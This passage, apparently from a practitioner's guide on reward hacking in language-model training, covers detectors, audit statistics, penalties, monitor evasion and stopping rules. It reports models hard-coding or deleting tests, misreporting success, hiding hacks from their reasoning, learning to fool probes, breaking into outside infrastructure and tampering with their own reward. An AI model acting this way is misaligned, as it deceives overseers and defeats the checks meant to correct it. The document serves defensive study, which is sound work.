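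Quan and colleagues also trained detectors on some datasets and tested them on one left out. The training improved average AUROC on five of six datasets, so training on known hacks usually helps detectors catch unfamiliar ones. Changing the transcript had less predictable effects. Removing the reasoning raised one small Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. A trainer should test a detector on labelled transcripts from the training environment, in the format the detector will receive.

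Finding the exact point where an agent cheated is harder still. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), Meta built a benchmark of 169 research-agent sessions that averaged 264 commands each, usually only one of which was the hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. The experimenters had inserted most of the hacks into ordinary sessions.

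Even a good detector produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 rewarded attempts are hacks, and a reviewer catches 90% of them while flagging 2.2% of the clean ones. It flags 180 hacks and about 216 clean attempts, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The reviewer is still useful for tracking trends, because if hacks rose to 10% of attempts, the share it flagged would rise from about 4% to 11%.

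### Reading a disagreement

The combination of verdicts narrows down what went wrong, and suggests what to examine first.

| Rewarded tests | Held-out tests | AI reviewer | Likely explanations | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Either | Hard-coding, tampering, or an honest mistake | Look for test values and edited files, and count the held-out failures |
| Pass | Pass | Objects | An error neither suite covers, a shortcut beside working code, or a false alarm | Turn the objection into a test and run it on a reference solution too |
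| Fail | Fail | Approves | A fault the reviewer missed, or tests that reject correct code | Run a second correct solution |
| Pass | Pass | Approves | Correct code, or false agreement | Audit a random sample |

The first pattern is the most direct sign of reward hacking. A single failure on an unusual input suggests an honest mistake, as in the four cases from EvilGenie, whereas failure on almost every new input suggests memorised answers. The trend over many tasks also helps distinguish mistakes from exploits, because honest mistakes should become rarer as a model improves, while a successful exploit becomes more common.

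The second pattern can be misleading because the same file can contain both a shortcut and a correct program. Jiang and colleagues found 150 sessions in which the model took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests. In nearly all of them, the model had written a routine that solved the hidden inputs but had also added special branches for the visible ones. The reward was deserved in the sense that the code worked, but the habit could become harmful on a task the model cannot solve.

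When both test suites reject code that the reviewer approves, the reviewer has often missed a bug. If this happens on most attempts at the same task, the tests may be wrong. EvilGenie included nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Codex hard-coded test cases on four of these nine problems and on one of the 145 sound problems, while Claude did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Problems with faulty tests are particularly bad for training because if every honest attempt fails and one hack passes, GRPO reinforces only the hack.

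Comments in the code may also have persuaded the reviewer. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, each copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code after seeing passing submissions from the copy before it. The trick of ending the program early spread along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more convincing. Comparing the reviewer's verdicts on the same code with and without comments would show whether the comments or the code had persuaded the reviewer.

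### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the most recent broad comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

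These rates include cheating on tests, but also crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a file that another team was using. The rates also describe finished models, not models still training against a flawed reward.

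Other tasks give very different figures. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 frontier models passed 41.5% of cybersecurity challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. This means that 37.1% of the passes were hacked, often because the model had looked up a published solution. Instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% at best. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Severe cases are rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it could not convert and then said it had converted the tests.

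Planted exploits can make such measurements more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into real terminal tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without a person or an AI judge. A trainer could mix a few tasks like this into the unrewarded evaluation. But these tasks only measure the use of planted exploits, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that an exploit was planted.

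In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, well above their scores on Gray Swan's benchmark. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

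It also describes a mistake that a human reviewer could easily make. The automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and a quick reading of the model's explanations suggested the grader was wrong. A closer look showed the grader was right, because the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code.

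## What to do when the sources disagree

When a second source rejects an output that has already earned a reward, the trainer doesn't yet know which source is wrong. It is best to measure first and change the training afterwards:

1. Save the model, the outputs and both sets of verdicts, and check that the scripts recorded them correctly.
2. Audit a random sample of the disagreements and a separate random sample of the agreements.
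3. Work out which source is wrong, on which tasks, and since when.
4. Check whether the task itself was unclear.
5. Choose a response, then repeat the audit on new outputs.

If the flagged behaviour could do harm outside the training environment, the trainer should pause the run before doing any of this.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a coding model has earned rewards for 10,000 solutions, and 8% of them are wrong. A second source, such as a set of held-out tests, rejects 60% of the wrong solutions and 4% of the right ones. That is 480 wrong solutions and 368 right ones, so 57% of its 848 rejections are correct. Both sources accept the other 9,152 solutions, of which 320 are wrong.

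The trainer knows none of these totals in advance. Reviewing every flag would reveal the 480 errors but none of the other 320. An audit of 500 randomly chosen agreements should find about 17 or 18 wrong solutions, which gives an estimated error rate among agreements of 3.5%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The agreements could then plausibly contain about 200 to 500 wrong solutions, which would mean the second source misses between 30% and 50% of the errors.

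If 848 reviews are too many, a random sample of 200 flagged solutions should turn up about 113 errors. Combining this sample with the 500 audits of unflagged solutions, and weighting each sample by the size of its group, gives an estimate that 8% of rewarded solutions are wrong, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Auditing 700 solutions chosen at random from the whole set would give a standard error of 1.0 points. Pooling the two samples without weights would give an estimate of 19%, which is too high because flagged solutions make up 29% of the audits but only 8.5% of all solutions.

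Auditing agreements also shows whether a drop in flags is good news. The table compares the starting case with three others.

| Situation | Flags | Wrong among flags | Wrong among agreements | Expected finds in 500 audited agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% wrong, second source rejects 60% of them | 848 | 480 (57%) | 320 (3.5%) | 17 or 18 |
| 4% wrong, second source rejects 60% of them | 624 | 240 (38%) | 160 (1.7%) | 8 or 9 |
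| 8% wrong, second source rejects 30% of them | 608 | 240 (39%) | 560 (6.0%) | 30 |
| 1% wrong, second source rejects 60% of them | 456 | 60 (13%) | 40 (0.4%) | 2 |

In the second row, the model has halved its errors. In the third, it makes as many errors as before, but the second source now misses most of them. The number and accuracy of the flags are almost the same in both cases, so the trainer can distinguish them only by auditing the agreements. An increase from 17 or 18 errors in an earlier audit to 30 is just under two standard errors, so the trainer should take another sample before concluding that the model has learned to evade the second source.

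When only 1% of solutions are wrong, about seven in eight flags are false alarms. Another reviewer can filter the flags if its errors are independent. A reviewer that confirmed 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms would leave about 94 flags, more than half of them correct.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for rare cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real computer system. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of them because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Trainers can make the same mistake by drawing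 audit samples from only part of what the model produced.

### Finding the source at fault

In the worked case, the rewarded tests were wrong about 480 of the flagged solutions and the held-out tests were wrong about 368, so both sources have faults. The trainer should sort the audited disagreements by task, type of fault and training step. If hundreds of wrong solutions use the same shortcut, the rewarded tests have a gap. If the false alarms cluster in a few tasks, the held-out tests for those tasks may check for something that isn't in the task instructions.

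To help find when a problem began, the trainer runs both sources at regular intervals on a fixed set of outputs with known verdicts. If a source's verdicts on this set change, the source has changed, for example because the judge was updated or the test environment broke. If those verdicts stay the same while the sources increasingly disagree about new outputs, the model's outputs have changed.

Reviewers need a reason they can check for upholding or dismissing a flag. For code, that means running the program, since AI judges that only read new tests were often wrong about what the tests would catch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. In the worked case, 43% of flags are false alarms, and in the bottom row of the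 table 87% are, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag in that row without looking would usually be right.

### Corruption or an unclear task

Two sources can also disagree because the request has two sensible readings. One way to check is to clarify the request and run the same model again.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents whose specification and tests contradicted each other. Under the original instructions, five of seven models cheated, in 88% of their runs overall. The other two, both versions of Claude, followed the specification without being told to. The experimenters then added one sentence stating which of the two sources took priority, and no model cheated in 280 runs. In 279 of them, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

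Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found a similar effect in chess. When a prompt told OpenAI's model Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play, Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition limiting "your ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to rule out a rate as high as 45%, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

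Neither result proves that the models had innocently misread the request, because a clearer instruction can prevent deliberate cheating as well as clear up a misunderstanding. Some of the coding agents acknowledged a prohibition but decided it applied only to normal cases, and Astra never disclosed in its final answer that it had used an engine.

Examining the task separately from the model is more reliable. The trainer can ask two people who have not seen any solutions to write down what the task requires. If their answers differ, the trainer should rewrite the task and stop counting either reading as an error. If their answers agree and the rewarded solution breaks the requirement, the reward was undeserved, whatever the model's reasoning.

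### Dropping, relabelling and repairing

The quickest response is to drop every flagged output from training. In the worked case, this lowers the share of wrong solutions among those rewarded from 8% to 3.5% without any audits. It also discards 368 correct solutions, and if those share a feature, such as an unusual algorithm, training reinforces that feature less. A model can also learn to get its failures dropped, as Composer did when Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The trainer should therefore track how many outputs are dropped from each task.

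Relabelling keeps the correct solutions. The trainer audits the flags, sets the reward of the 480 wrong solutions to zero and leaves the other 368 rewards unchanged. The audits have to finish before the model learns from those solutions, which is difficult in a run that updates every few minutes. Relabelling therefore suits human preference data better, because the trainer can correct the labels before training a reward model on them. The projected audit correction described earlier also uses the audited errors to push the model away from similar errors. Neither method fixes the faulty source, so it will make the same mistakes on the next batch.

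Repairing the source prevents those mistakes, but it can take a long time. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

Repairing a test suite doesn't remove a habit the model has already learned. During training, Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. The model also earned a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments responsible.

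### Discounting an uncertain reward

A trainer can give a disputed output's reward less weight instead of dropping the output. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures the spread among several estimates of how much reward an action will eventually bring, and the spread among several annotators' scores. As either spread grows, the reward counts for less.

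This method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, compared with other training methods. Singha also tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots. Safety violations stayed close to zero when the annotations contained 10% to 30% noise. However, the three annotators were simulated, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to language models.

Reducing rewards where the estimates or annotators disagree assumes that those rewards are the most likely to be wrong. This assumption fails when the sources make the same mistakes. In the worked case, the 320 wrong solutions that both sources approve would keep their full reward, while the 368 correct ones that the second source rejects would lose part of theirs. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a reduced reward can count against a correct attempt. If three correct attempts receive 1, 1 and a reduced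 0.5, the average is 0.83, and training makes the third attempt less likely.

Multiplying a disputed reward by a weight below 1 lowers the reward only if it is positive. A weight of 0.5 raises a reward of −1 to −0.5, so a disputed bad output would be treated better than an undisputed one. A trainer who uses negative rewards should move disputed rewards towards the bottom of the scale instead of towards zero.

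### Penalties and evasion

A penalty lowers the reward of any output that the second source flags. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda tested penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with known flaws. In the first, the model wrote programs and could replace the tests that checked them. In the second, it answered medical questions and earned half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could gain more reward by inventing details than it lost for inaccuracy. They repeated every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

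One study used two kinds of real monitor: a probe that read the model's internal activations and a larger language model acting as judge. For comparison, it simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them. In the programming environment, the simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Most runs with a real monitor still ended in reward hacking. The real monitors' errors followed patterns that the model learned to exploit during training, which it could not do with random errors.

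The rewards show why this matters. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. The model solved about 35% of the problems honestly at the point where hacking usually took hold. With a 90% accurate monitor, the average rewards were

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work gets more reward here, but only while the monitor catches at least 75% of hacks. A model can push the detection rate below that threshold by learning to make its hacks slightly harder to detect. Hacking can also get more reward when the monitor's errors are random. With a 70% accurate monitor, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt.

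Wong and colleagues then varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward by changing the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged an attempt. They also compared penalties proportional to the monitor's score, fixed penalties, and dropping flagged attempts. Stronger interventions suppressed hacking better. When the monitor was a probe, stronger interventions also led the model to change its activations more in ways that lowered the probe's score, although this link was weaker (a correlation magnitude of 0.24, compared with 0.65 for suppression). Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking at all. In the strongest setting, 40% of the runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts prevented the change in activations, but hacks that the probe had never recognised still spread.

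An accidental penalty can spoil a source of evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

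A trainer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the reward was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

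### The case for penalising anyway

Leaving hacks unpenalised is also risky, because every hack that earns a reward makes the next one more likely. Wong and colleagues got much better results from penalties after they used a stronger judge, had it flag more attempts, and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. In the medical environment, these changes lowered hacking to the rate of a model trained without the flaw and did not reduce performance. In the biography environment, where the original judge had no effect, they suppressed hacking completely. A probe helped little there because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

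Easier problems help because honest attempts at them earn more reward. In the programming environment, every unmonitored run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones. By the calculation above, raising the honest success rate from 35% to 60% would raise the average reward for an honest attempt to 2. Hacking would then earn more than honest work only if the monitor caught fewer than half of the hacks. These results come from one small model and loopholes that the experimenters knew in advance, so they show that penalties can work, but not how often they will.

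Economics offers a more general argument. In Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, an agent gains G by breaking a rule. In simplified form, a random audit deters it if

chance of an audit × chance that the evidence survives × penalty > G

If G is 2, the trainer audits 5% of outputs, and 90% of violations leave evidence that survives, a penalty of 45 is enough. If only 10% do, the penalty must exceed 400. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, no penalty will work. The agent must also have no way to learn in advance which outputs the trainer will audit. Gans and Holden show that tougher auditing deters some agents but leads those that still break the rules to conceal more, so the share of violations caught can fall.

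Very large penalties are harder to apply in training than this formula suggests. GRPO usually divides each attempt's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, a single penalised attempt can't fall more than about 3.9 standard deviations below the average, whether the penalty is 45 or 4,500. If all 16 attempts contain the same hack and an audit catches one, the other 15 score above the average, and the updates that reinforce the hack roughly cancel the one that discourages it. Training therefore needs either a method that preserves the size of the penalty or enough audits that most groups include both honest attempts and caught hacks.

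A trainer can also reduce G by giving some credit for stopping. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden note that the agents expected disqualification at worst, so on a task they could not solve legitimately, an unauthorised attempt was never worse for them than giving up. If reporting that a task is impossible earned a small reward, an unauthorised attempt could leave them worse off than stopping. The reward has to stay small, or the model may decline difficult work, as Composer did when asking questions carried no penalty.

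Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, doubts that better penalties can solve the problem. If breaking a safety rule still earns more reward on average after penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make the model better at avoiding the monitor. Baum's argument is strongest when one undetected violation could be disastrous. For ordinary coding shortcuts, a penalty that removes most of them may be worth the risk if it is based on evidence the model cannot alter, such as the results of running its program on a separate machine.

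### Keeping one source out of the reward

Once a trainer penalises whatever the held-out tests reject, those tests gradually stop being an independent check, so at least one source should stay out of the reward.

The outside source also needs different weaknesses from the sources used in training. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one AI judge, then tested three other judges, which had played no part in training, on its outputs. The first judge's accuracy had fallen by 43% and the other three judges' by 30% to 34%, so most of what the model had learned against the first judge also worked on the others. Held-out tests with new inputs, outcome data or human audits are better candidates for the outside source than another language model reading the same text.

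Sources can leak into the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and that had also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the error. If 8% of examples are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing them all. A separate leak affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one.

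Redwood Research also suggests a test that works on a larger scale. The trainer changes only the reasoning in a saved example, recomputes the reward and checks whether it changed by more than its usual random variation. The same test works for any source that should not affect the reward. For held-out tests, the trainer would change only their recorded verdict.

A source stays reliable for longer when its flags have less influence on training. Dropping flagged outputs has less influence than penalising them, and using flags only to choose what people audit has less still. A sensible arrangement is to let the second source trigger audits, change tasks and tests only on the basis of those audits, and keep a third source for measuring the result. If the trainer later decides to penalise what the second source flags, a new source should replace it as a check before the penalties begin.

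### Stopping the run

The conditions for stopping are best written down before the run starts, because stopping wastes computing time and a trainer under pressure to finish will find reasons to continue. For errors like those in the worked case, the condition should depend on audited error rates, because a rule based on raw flags would respond mostly to false alarms once errors became rare. Dangerous behaviour needs a faster rule. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an automatic pause at OpenAI that takes effect if nobody resolves an alert within 30 minutes.

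An experiment by Anthropic supports stopping early. Its researchers trained a large model on 80 real environments that other models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training. An ordinary training run would have a far lower concentration of flawed environments, so the experiment shows what unchecked reward hacking can lead to but doesn't predict the effect of a few bad tasks.

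Suppose the audit in the worked case shows that 350 of the 480 flagged errors use the same shortcut, which affects 40 tasks and first appeared at step 120. Suppose also that 250 of the 368 false alarms come from 15 tasks with unclear instructions. The trainer should stop the run, repair the tests for the 40 tasks, rewrite the 15 unclear tasks, and resume from a model saved before step 120. The held-out tests should stay out of the reward. After resuming, the trainer should audit another 500 cases where the sources agree. If there are fewer flags but the sources are still wrong in about 3.5% of the cases where they agree, the repair has removed errors that the second source could detect and left the others.
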